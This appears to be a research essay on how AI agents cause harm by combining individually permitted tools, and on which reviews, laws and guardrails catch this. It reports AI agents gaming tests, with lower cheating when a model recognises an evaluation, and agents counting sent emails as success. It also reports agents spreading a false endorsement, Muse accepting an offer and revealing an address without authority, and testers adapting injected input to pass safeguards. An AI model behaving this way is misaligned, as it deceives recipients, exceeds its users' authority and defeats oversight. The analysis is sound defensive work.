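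Tests may also make some new models look better than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a firm that tries out its agent on invented customers may see better behaviour than its real customers will get.

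## How common are faults that appear only when tools are combined?

Most experiments so far put agents in invented firms, so they reveal little about what share of real workflows go wrong because tools are combined. The closest evidence comes from a search for faults in the code of popular agents, a count of how often ordinary tasks combine results, and several incidents in which agents sent messages nobody had asked for.

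### Faults in 20 popular agents

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched 20 open-source agent applications for security faults. Each had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The study looked for five operations that can do serious damage if an outsider controls the input: running a system command, running program code, requesting a network address, querying a database, and filling in a template that may itself contain code.

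In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they can run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

The researchers' software searched the tools' source code for every tool whose input could reach one of the five operations, then worked backwards to the tools that could supply that input, directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discarded chains of tools that no realistic task would need. For each remaining chain, the software looked for a request that made the agent carry out every step five times in a row. It then introduced hostile input and recorded a fault only if that input demonstrably reached the dangerous operation.

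| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Tools that can reach a dangerous operation | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains the agent carried out reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed faults | 365 |
| Confirmed faults that need more than one tool | 302 |

Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one fault. Most of the candidate chains were real. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found every link valid in 183. Without the search for chains, the software found only 63 faults, so testing one tool at a time would have missed about five in six of the faults.

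That proportion describes the faults that testers found, so a deployer cannot use it to estimate how often an agent causes harm in actual use. The testers supplied all the hostile input themselves. They played a malicious user for 225 of the faults and planted the input in material that the agent read for the other 140. They also kept adapting the input when the model's own safeguards blocked it, and would otherwise have confirmed 132 faults instead of 365. A sales employee who wants more replies to a renewal offer does not supply hostile input or rework it to get past safeguards.

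The proportion also depends on how one counts faults. The 365 faults end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so some tools must account for more than one fault. If five tools can feed text to a tool that runs commands, one careless design may be counted as five multi-tool faults, and a single repair could remove all five. Wu and colleagues recommend replacing a tool that runs any command with one that runs a fixed command and checks its arguments. A developer may therefore be able to fix a fault by changing one tool even if an attacker needs two to exploit it, much as a better message tool would fix the consent problem in the constructed mailing.

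The study that found the 302 faults established that such faults exist and can be found quickly. On average, the software confirmed its first fault in an application after about 19 minutes. The study did not establish that the risk from combined tools "is already materializing", although Schneider and colleagues cite the faults as evidence of this. The study's researchers ran the applications on one computer of their own, and they note that network restrictions or missing credentials can stop a chain from working.

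The study's results also don't apply to mailings like the constructed one, because the firm's three tools could all pass its tests. The database tool accepts a list of permitted fields but no free-form query text, and the message tool accepts the name of an approved template, so neither gives an outsider control of a dangerous operation. The number of harmful combinations in these applications could therefore be higher or lower than the 302 faults found.

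Older attack studies suggest the same. *Les Dissonances* (2025) used an automatic scanner and found that attackers could exploit 75% of the tools in its sample, though that result is more than a year and a half old. Schneider and colleagues summarise 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, in which eight models that are now old completed harmful chains of harmless-looking steps more than 90% of the time.

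### How often ordinary tasks combine results

Spera, whose theorem shows that separately safe capabilities can be unsafe together, also counted how often tasks include the kind of step the theorem needs, one that requires several earlier results at once. In the travel example, the agent can work out the best price only after it has the traveller's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

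Such a step appeared in 383 (42.6%) of 900 tasks from two public benchmarks. The rate was 47.4% for tasks from ToolBench, which contains records of agents calling tools, and 36.5% for those from TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into the tools they need.

Combining results is therefore a normal part of multi-tool work. A firm cannot treat it as a warning sign, because both its useful visit notices and the improper mailing combine results. Spera also says the figures do not show that any safety incident occurred.

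The lower percentage, from TaskBench, is easier to trust because the benchmark comes with labels, verified by people, that show which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program had to infer the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the tasks by hand and agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this score measures their agreement with each other, not how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program may count too many dependencies or too few, and plans to test it on two more benchmarks, whose rows in the results table were still empty in March 2026.

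In 38.2% of cases in the same paper, a simple planning program started a combined step before all of its inputs had arrived. This is a rate of scheduling errors, though it is easy to misread as a rate of unsafe behaviour. A harmful workflow can avoid such errors completely. In the constructed example, the agent sends the mailing only once it has both the addresses and the hours.

The other 57.4% of tasks may also be unsafe, since repeating one permitted message can exceed the firm's monthly contact limit.

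### Thank-you letters from the AI Village

The best-documented case of agents writing to strangers comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Sage gives a group of agents their own computers, a group chat and an open-ended goal, and publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as possible by the end of the week. They told the agents that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, according to the kickoff message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

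The agents sent hundreds of emails thanking programmers, teachers and researchers for their work. According to the project's own summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day the agents had recorded 157 acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, but other evidence confirms the main events.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used logs to reconstruct how one email was sent. Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in the public record of a change to Go's code. It then wrote six paragraphs of thanks, sent them, and checked that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. It recorded this as the day's third completed act, after letters to the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido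 van Rossum. Pike responded with a furious public post. Van Rossum replied only "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not kind.

The agents had replaced the organisers' measure of success, confirmation that people were pleased, with one they could check themselves, confirmation that messages had left the outbox. According to the summary, they had received one clearly positive reply by Christmas Day, so under the original rule their 157 acts had produced very little confirmed success.

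The organisers' standards permitted every call in this workflow, including reading public code and sending email. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison that the agents had email accounts so that the organisers could see how they handled real tasks. The organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email only after the complaints. The agents' method of finding addresses worked even for programmers who had hidden theirs from their profiles. The case is weaker evidence about a deployer with strict controls. AWS's guidance requires a person to approve outgoing emails, and the AI Village had no such step. Willison argued that the agents should not have been able to write to strangers without human review. A reviewer who saw the letter to Pike might have stopped it, but approving a single thank-you template, as the firm's sales manager approved the renewal offer, would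 not have shown the reviewer how many people were going to receive it.

Taking away the email accounts might not have been enough. Willison at first preferred that to a new instruction, then noticed that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for a free account elsewhere. After the organisers banned unsolicited email, the agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, so the organisers soon extended the ban to sending those contributions and commenting on the projects.

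### An earlier campaign with invented endorsements

Agents had sent similar letters before the December ones. In November 2025, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* described two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Their goals were to reduce global poverty, for which they had built a benefits eligibility checker, and to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents decided on their own that both projects needed an email campaign. Most of the addresses were invented, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. There were more than 120 emails for the puzzle game alone, according to an automatically written summary on AI Digest.

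These calls were permitted too, since the organisers had not yet restricted unsolicited email. The messages also contained false claims that a check on one email would probably have missed. The charity Heifer International had declined to use the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported this to the other agents but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and the agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote to other organisations that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world, although its own notes still recorded the rejection. That email looked like an ordinary endorsement, and a reader would have needed Heifer's earlier reply to recognise it as false.

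The model mattered here too. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent seven emails, and OpenAI's o3 sent none. AI Village found Gemini's emails truthful. Two campaigns are too few to rank these models, all of which are now old, but they show that access to an email account did not by itself produce a mass mailing.

Binksmith later said the organisers should probably have changed the instructions during the poverty project. The organisers had watched the agents write to strangers for weeks before anyone famous complained. Most recipients who disliked the messages probably deleted them, so complaints are a poor measure of how often agents send unwanted messages.

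### Personal agents in autumn 2026

Since then, companies have begun to offer the public agents that read people's messages and reply for them. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, had more than 10 million downloads within about two months. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report (Paul, 2026), describes more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted things Muse did. In several, the agent sent its own user an unrequested message. One employee who used Muse for tide and weather reports received two bank balances, despite never having discussed banking with it. Another was reminded to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, but had not knowingly given Muse access to it.

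The Signal case shows how a permission can reach further than the user expects. Reuters reproduced it with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it read them from the phone's notifications, using a permission from the initial setup instead of Meta's tool for connecting apps. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility features. Both devices technically permitted every step, but one employee had not realised that access to notifications included access to private conversations. A colleague found that the notification permission was on by default.

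Whether the calls behind the bank balances were permitted depends on where the numbers came from. If Muse took them from another customer's account, it broke a basic access rule, and the fault has little to do with combining tools. If Muse made them up, no private data was involved. Reuters could not establish which happened. Meta called the cases isolated incidents. It said that the model had made up many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with them.

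Dividing the number of these posts by 10 million downloads would not show how common the problems are. The posts come from Meta's own staff, who had a feedback group for reporting problems and may have noticed more of them than other users did. Other users may also have had problems that never reached Reuters.

Another case involved someone outside the system, a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, let Muse manage his listings there for a day. Muse accepted the buyer's low offer, gave him Robb's home address and told him to come when Robb was out. According to *Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, the buyer drove to the building with his wife and daughter to collect a used keyboard. When he wrote that he was outside, Muse answered in Robb's name, "Yep I'm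 here!"

Unlike the people who received the AI Village's unsolicited letters, this buyer had asked about the keyboard. According to the blog, Robb had allowed Muse to handle conversations with buyers and had entered the address as the collection point, so Muse had permission to use both the messaging tool and the address. Robb said he had not authorised it to accept a lower price or to decide when to reveal where he lived. He then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he tested it with friends, it sent the address again.

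Blocking the address in every message would have prevented this, but also stopped Muse from completing a sale, because a buyer needs to know where to collect the item. The same message is appropriate once Robb has agreed to a price and a time, but dangerous before then.

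## Why do reviews of components miss the combined workflow?

A reviewer who tested Muse's messaging tool before launch could have confirmed that it delivers the right text to the right buyer. The test would not have covered whether Robb had agreed to a price, because that is not part of the tool. Reviews of the firm's three tools, however careful, would also miss the constructed mailing. There are too many combinations to check, and the harm depends on the firm's data and purposes, which a tool's reviewer does not see. Several organisations also share responsibility for the workflow, and most tests focus more on whether an agent completed its task than on what else it did.

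### More combinations than anyone can review

Suppose the firm's registry grows to 32 approved tools, and one person who works 2,000 hours a year needs half an hour for each review.

| What to review | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 32 | 16 hours |
| Pairs (32 × 31 / 2) | 496 | About six weeks |
| Groups of three (32 × 31 × 30 / 6) | 4,960 | More than a year |
| Ordered sequences of five calls (32⁵) | 33,554,432 | About 8,400 years |

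Reviewers would also have to check more combinations whenever a tool is added or updated. A 33rd tool would add 32 pairs and 496 groups of three, and an update to one of the existing tools would require them to recheck 31 pairs and 465 groups of three.

These numbers overstate the difficulty, because most combinations are harmless and a reviewer can first sort the tools by what they do. If six of the 32 tools read personal data, two set times and four contact customers, only 48 groups of three (6 × 2 × 4) could produce a mailing like the one in the constructed example. Spera's closure covers all 32 tools in one run, provided someone has written the right rules.

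Deployers can also limit how many tools an agent has at once. The reference agent in *CRM-Agent-Bench* has 25 tools for customer support, but software sorts each incoming message into one category and gives the agent only that category's tools for its reply. This reduces the number of ways the agent can combine tools within a reply. But the conversation carries over when the category changes, so the agent can still look something up in one reply and act on it in another. Of the benchmark's 555 tasks, 133 involve more than one capability.

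Sorting therefore reduces the combinations to a manageable number, but it leaves the reviewer with a group of three tools that can send either the improper mailing or the useful notices of engineers' visits.

### Facts that a tool's reviewer does not have

The scheduler's maker may sell it to hospitals for appointment reminders and to shops for sales campaigns. Its reviewers can confirm that the scheduler runs the right tool at the right time, but they cannot know that this firm recorded when its customers read messages in order to prevent missed appointments, or that its sign-up form promised not to send offers to people who left a box empty.

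Nannini and colleagues propose that a company find out which EU laws apply to its agent by listing everything the agent can do. The company asks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes on an online platform or operates in a regulated sector, then combines the answers. For the firm, this would correctly show that the GDPR applies, because the database and the message tool both handle personal data. It would not show whether the firm may use the opening hours to time an offer, because the answers would be the same for an agent that only sent visit notices.

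According to the same paper, an agent that sends a marketing email without human approval is unlikely to create an unacceptable risk. That is reasonable for one email, but the problems with this mailing lie in how the agent chose the 8,000 recipients and when to email them.

The GDPR requires one kind of review that looks at the whole workflow. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and Nannini and colleagues list this duty for agents that profile people systematically. The assessment describes what the organisation will do with the data and why. A data protection officer who had to write "we use the hours at which customers read visit notices to schedule offers" would find the problem hard to overlook.

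However, nobody at the firm planned to do this. The employee asked for more responses, and the agent worked out the rest during the run. An assessment that lists only planned uses would therefore miss it. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) advises that adding an agent to an existing process will often change the data processing enough to require a new assessment. The new assessment would help here only if the firm considered what the agent could do with all the data it can access, as well as what the firm wants it to do.

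### Responsibility split between organisations

Four organisations may each have tested part of the firm's system.

| Organisation | What it can test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | Whether the scheduler runs the right tool on time | How the agent chose the time |
| Model maker | How the model behaves in general tests | The firm's tools, customers and promises |
| Agent provider | Whether the agent completes typical sales tasks | The sign-up form, and the reason for recording the hours |
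| Deployer | The whole workflow, on its own data | Details of how the model was trained, and often the staff to run the tests |

The first three could each do an honest review and deliver a sound product. Only the deployer has all the facts that make the mailing improper, and those facts may be spread across several departments. The sales manager approved the template, the IT department approved the tools, and someone else wrote the form.

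EU law does not always make clear who must assess the whole system. Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may combine one company's model, another's software for running agents and a deployer's own settings. Each company must then work out for itself whether it counts as a provider. A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

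A product that contains several agents raises the same problem. If one agent delegates work to three specialist agents, the product may count as one AI system or as four, depending on whether companies also sell the specialists separately. If it counts as four, it could need four assessments. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for impact assessments, gives no method for including the people whom the specialists' actions affect, according to Nannini and colleagues. For example, a firm might assign visit notices to one agent and offers to another so that only the first has the opening hours. Both agents could pass separate assessments without anyone checking whether the first writes the hours into customer notes that the second can read.

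Data protection law is clearer about who is responsible for the result. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, it confirms that the controller remains legally responsible even when an agent acts autonomously. The controller is the organisation that deploys the agent and decides why and essentially how it processes personal data. The Dutch authority warned the same month that the deploying organisation remains fully accountable. The firm could therefore not excuse the 6,000 improper messages by saying that the agent had picked the recipients.

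If an outside company runs the agent for the firm, the two need to agree in advance who is the controller and whether the outside company only processes data on the controller's behalf. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the AEPD acknowledges that this is harder when an agent acts autonomously.

The guidance makes the firm responsible, but the firm has to find the fault itself. According to its summary, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) does not analyse whether any specific use of an agent complies with the law. It does include practical measures, such as a "rule of 2" on which abilities an agent may combine without human oversight, and keeping an agent's memory separate for each processing activity. Separate memories would prevent the firm's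 agent from carrying over what it learned about customers' habits while arranging visits. But in the constructed example the agent reads the hours from the database, so the firm would have to separate the database permissions too.

### Why a marketing agent may need no assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act could in principle fill this gap, because providers must assess high-risk systems before putting them on the market. This conformity assessment tests the system against the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

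Marketing is not on the list, and Nannini and colleagues do not mark sales and marketing agents as high-risk, so the firm could start using its agent without a conformity assessment. The agent would need one if it also judged customers' creditworthiness, for instance to decide who may pay for a service plan in instalments.

Other parts of EU law cover the mailing only partly:

- The AI Act bans harmful manipulation, and the EU's AI Office considers this ban particularly relevant to agents. But an ordinary renewal offer that arrives when people usually read their email very probably falls far short of it.
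- The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected software to protect it against attack. It does not require that an agent cause no harm in normal operation, and it may not apply at all to an agent that a company offers purely as an online service.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU rule on product safety requires anyone to check in advance whether such an agent will harm people in normal use. The GDPR and the rules on unsolicited messages still apply to the agent's actions, but regulators will usually learn of a violation only after customers complain.

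Even high-risk agents do not need the assessment yet. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

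- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The regulation gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. By October 2026 only one of the planned standards had appeared, and it concerns how providers manage quality.

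### When an agent outgrows its assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider assesses a system once for its intended purpose, and must assess it again after a "substantial modification". This is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to agents. Choosing tools from a documented list is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and described this behaviour in advance, but an agent retraining itself on data it encounters in use may well be one. The hardest case they describe is an agent that goes beyond its documented uses by combining its tools.

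The hard case can look just like the harmless one, because both may involve only documented tools. Suppose a provider has assessed a recruitment agent that ranks CVs and books interviews. After some months, the agent begins to rank candidates higher if they accept calendar invitations quickly. Its model and tools have not changed, but its rankings now depend on something nobody assessed, which may put people with children or a second job at a disadvantage.

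According to Nannini and colleagues, the rules on modified products were written for software updates, which happen on a definite date. The recruitment agent's change has no such date. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers regularly save the agent's list of tools, its memory and its policies, compare its behaviour with a baseline from the first assessment, and reassess it when the difference exceeds a set limit. They argue that a provider who cannot trace such changes cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market. They call this the current legal position, but under the new dates it will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

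### Tests that mostly check for success

A baseline's value depends on the tests behind it. Each task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* has its own list of checks, and the agent passes if it meets them all. The list includes actions the agent must take for 529 of the 555 tasks, but it includes things the agent must not do or change for only 165.

None of the 21 marketing tasks, which include relaunching a campaign to the most engaged customers, has such a prohibition. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, passed all 21 in the main round of tests, but those tasks did not measure whether the models would respect a customer's refusal. In a sales example from the same benchmark, by contrast, the agent must stop if a potential customer has opted out, and it must get approval before scheduling a message.

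In one payment task, only a check on the final loyalty points balance revealed the agent's mistake. A customer made a $15.50 purchase, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. When the simulated customer pressed for more details, the agent repeated all four steps. It had made every required call in the right order with valid arguments, and its reply was acceptable, but the customer now had 310 points.

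In another task, a user asked to move an appointment that belonged to someone else. Thirteen of the 16 systems tried to cancel the existing booking, and the software refused each attempt. Twelve of those 13 still passed the check on their replies to the user, so a test of the replies alone would have missed nearly all of the attempts.

Across the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs. This rate doesn't show how often they would comply when able to break a rule, because in 42.6% of the runs that restricted particular tools, the agent never had a restricted tool available. An agent that does little also has fewer chances to break rules. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2%, but it made the fewest tool calls of the 16 systems and came 14th in completing tasks.

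Prohibitions are harder to write than requirements because a designer can list the steps a task needs but has to imagine what might go wrong. Some other benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing more of the database before and after the run, which can catch changes that nobody thought to forbid. The comparison would still not show why the agent scheduled an offer for 21:00.

A tester can find out whether the agent uses customers' opening hours to choose send times by changing the data. The tester gives each invented customer a random opening hour, asks the agent for more responses and counts how many send times match. If many more match than chance would produce, the agent used the hours. This test takes little work, but someone first has to suspect that the agent might use the hours this way.

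### Reviews that look for dangerous combinations

Some security work does cover how an agent could misuse permitted tools. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that tool misuse, along with agents gaining excess privileges, is the most frequently reported category of threat. They say OWASP recommends placing controls where tool calls run, outside the model. They also cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not prevent an agent from doing harm with its legitimate permissions.

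Reviewers can use a list like this as a reminder to check combinations, but it does not test any particular agent. A category may also be reported most often because it is the easiest to notice, so the firm cannot use the ranking to judge how likely its own agent is to misuse its tools.

Chen and Cong (2025), in *AgentGuard*, propose a method that does test the agent. They use the agent's own planner, the model that decides which tools to call, because it already knows the tools and has permission to run them. The method has four steps:

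1. The planner describes workflows that would violate a security principle, especially ones that combine several tools.
2. It writes a test for each workflow, including a way to detect the harm, and runs the test in a protected environment.
3. A second component writes a rule to prevent each harm that occurred.
4. The planner runs the test again with the rule in place, to see whether the rule blocks the harm.

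Chen and Cong built a prototype for a hackathon and tried it on one coding agent, Aider, running on GPT-4o. The planner refused to describe unsafe workflows until they told it that it was also an expert in the task. It then invented workflows that used tools it did not have. Telling it not to make things up had no noticeable effect, but having it list its tools first helped. Most of the prototype's tests ran without errors, but most of the rules did not work because the model referred to file security labels that nobody had created. Only "a very few" rules passed all four steps, and the paper gives no counts.

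A current model would probably write much better rules, but other limits would remain. The method assumes that the planner cooperates and does not hide unsafe workflows, and a finished list does not show how many unsafe workflows the planner missed. The method also looks for violations of security principles, and the constructed mailing violates none. To find the mailing, the planner would need to see the sign-up form and know why the firm recorded the hours.

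Another weakness of the fourth step is that it checks whether a rule blocks the harm, but not whether the agent can still do its job. A rule that stopped the firm's agent from sending any messages would pass, even though customers would no longer learn when the engineer was coming.

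## Which automatic rules can judge a whole workflow, and what do they block?

A good rule would stop the constructed mailing but still let the firm send notices of engineers' visits. This is difficult because both workflows read customer records, set a time and send a message. Researchers designed most published rules to stop attackers from stealing data, and these rules usually allow both workflows or block both.

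### The rule of two

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for such agents because an attacker's email can get them to forward the user's private messages.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

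- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The mailing agent has access to private data and sends messages. But its queries return only customer numbers, email addresses and hours, which give an outsider little room to hide instructions. The rule therefore allows it to run without supervision. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable agent has the same two properties. That agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, and its developers filter out data from untrusted authors.

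If the firm's agent also read customers' replies, it would have all three properties and need supervision. So would an agent that arranges visits and reads replies such as "please come after four". The rule would depend on whether an agent reads customers' messages, not on whether it sends offers or notices.

Meta lists "proliferation of spam" and agent mistakes among the risks that the rule of two does not cover. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, nevertheless includes the rule in its guidance on agents, and Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* suggests that businesses may treat the guidance's safeguards as a compliance checklist. But complying with the rule would not have prevented the mailing.

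AEPD's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, recommends circuit breakers, which fit this case better. They halt an agent automatically when they detect an anomaly such as mass access to data. A breaker that trips above 1,000 customer records would stop the mailing agent at its third query. But it would also stop an analyst who needs the same records for a chart, and miss an improper mailing to 900 people.

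### Combining the tools' labels

Schneider and colleagues, whose scheme produced the example of three tools with no common zone, judge a set of tools before the agent uses any of them. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data can be: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted. The policy also states whether the data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, and where and for how long the tool may run. It sets some standard security controls to "allow", "restrict" or "deny".

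When a session starts, the software combines the policies as follows:

1. For each security control, it adopts the strictest setting of any tool.
2. It gives the whole session the highest sensitivity label of any tool. In the stricter "clearance" mode, it rejects the session if any tool has a lower label than that.
3. If one tool's data must stay inside, it applies this ban to the whole session.
4. It rejects the session if any tool can send data out while such a ban applies, or while the session's label is Confidential or higher.
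5. It keeps only the network zones open to every tool, and rejects the session if none remains.
6. It rejects the session if a control on outgoing data is at "deny", some tool can send data out, and the session's label is above Public.

Adding a tool can tighten the restrictions on a workflow but never loosen them. Reviewers therefore do not have to check whether a new tool weakens an old restriction, but the firm also cannot make a blocked combination acceptable by adding a tool that checks consent.

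Schneider and colleagues tested the scheme on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In clearance mode, it blocked 79.2% of the 120 pairs of policies and 95.5% of the 560 groups of three. In the more lenient "taint" mode, which does not require every tool to have the session's label, it blocked 42.5% of the pairs and 60.5% of the groups of three.

These rates depend on how a catalogue distributes its labels, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. In taint mode, a combination passed only if all its policies kept data inside the organisation or all of them handled only public data. Twelve of the 16 policies keep data inside and three handle only public data, so 221 groups of three pass. Nobody sorted the combinations into harmful and useful ones, so the rates do not show how many of either the scheme blocks.

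The catalogue includes the three kinds of tool in the constructed example. The database is labelled Confidential, and the scheduler and email sender are labelled Internal. Clearance mode rejects the combination because the labels differ, and taint mode rejects it because Confidential data could leave through the email sender. Either mode would stop the mailing, but it would also stop the visit notices.

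Suppose the firm relabels its customer records as Internal. All three tools then have the same label, but the catalogue still blocks them because the email policy sets a control on outgoing data to "deny", which makes the email sender incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue. Read literally, the last step would reject the email sender even by itself, since it sends out data labelled Internal. If the firm relaxes that control to "restrict" and the tools share a network zone, both the visit notices and the mailing pass. No choice of labels would allow the notices and block the mailing, because a policy does not record what a message is for.

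Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking by arguing that a firm can notice and correct a wrongly blocked workflow but may be unable to undo a harmful one. This argument works well for a law firm's confidential memos. But a repair business that cannot tell customers when the engineer is coming will soon relax the labels, leaving it with no protection against the mailing.

### Following the data during a run

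Labels on tools are coarse, because a tool that can open confidential files may open only public ones in a particular session. Taint tracking is more precise because it marks the data by its source or sensitivity and carries the mark through every later step. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then looks up employees' salaries. The software allows all of this, but it blocks the agent's next step, uploading a file to the cloud, and ends the session. An agent that had never opened the salaries could have uploaded the file. This precision does not help the firm much, because every visit notice starts with a customer's record.

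*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that combines such tracking with mandatory access control, in which central rules override what individual users or programs would permit. SEAgent draws a graph of each run, with an arrow for every call and every result. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how serious its effects are, and whether its results are trustworthy or personal. Before each call, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of forbidden paths.

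One of its rules blocks actions with serious effects after the agent has read unverified outside content. The mailing would pass this rule because the agent read only the firm's own database. Another rule blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. If the firm labelled its customer records that way, this rule would block both offers and visit notices.

The rule might still miss the mailing, because it names the email tool and the firm's agent calls the scheduler. The scheduler sends the messages hours or days later, after SEAgent has cleared its graph. The firm would have to extend the rule to the scheduler or attach the data's label to every scheduled task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, says more generally that a limit on who may receive data must also apply to the tools and agents that the first agent hands work to.

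In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on another benchmark, where the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% with SEAgent. The drop was larger for tasks with two tools, from 74.39% to 50.00%, though they call the average difference modest.

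The rules probably did not cause that drop, because they blocked none of the two-tool tasks in a version of the benchmark without SEAgent's memory component. That component clears the agent's context after each round and selects what to bring back, so it may have left out something the agent needed. The rules wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which counted as unverified, before it tried to record health data or register an appointment.

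Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when someone attacks them, but in the mailing the agent does so without an attack. The rules would still apply, since they block a forbidden path whatever led the agent to take it. However, the security tests consist of attacks, so the attackers' success rate of zero doesn't show how often SEAgent would stop a careless agent.

*ToolGuardian*, which blocks an agent from passing database records to GitHub, judges workflows by logical rules about the tools, the task and the order of the calls. It judged all 20 test workflows correctly. Its developers also wrote the policy as ordinary program code, then removed the rules about combinations. That version still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight combined workflows, so those rules were essential. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because the developers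 designed the test workflows together with the rules.

When ToolGuardian had the most information about eight harmless tools, including their source code, its logical rules rejected two and admitted the other six only with restrictions.

Its rule on sensitive data allows exceptions for particular workflows. The firm could make one for visit notices and leave offers blocked, which would stop the mailing. But the firm also wants to send offers to the 2,500 customers who asked for them. If it makes an exception for offers too, the rule no longer prevents the agent from writing to the other 7,500 or using their reading hours.

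### Why rules against leaks fit the mailing poorly

The mailing leaks nothing, because the firm messaging each customer already holds that customer's record. A leak rule could block it only by treating customers as outsiders, and it would then block visit notices to them too.

Rules about where data came from work no better here. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes policies that may require an email tool's arguments to come from the user's request, verified tool results or explicit approval. The customer numbers in the mailing are verified tool results, so they would meet this requirement.

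| Rule | Improper mailing | Visit notices |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of two, if the agent reads nothing from outsiders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Combined labels, with customer records Confidential | Blocked | Blocked |
| Combined labels, with records Internal and the email control relaxed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No scheduling or sending after highly sensitive personal data | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email arguments only from trusted sources | Allowed | Allowed |

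Data moves improperly inside the firm when hours recorded for visits end up in a sales schedule. A rule can catch this only if it accounts for why the firm has the data.

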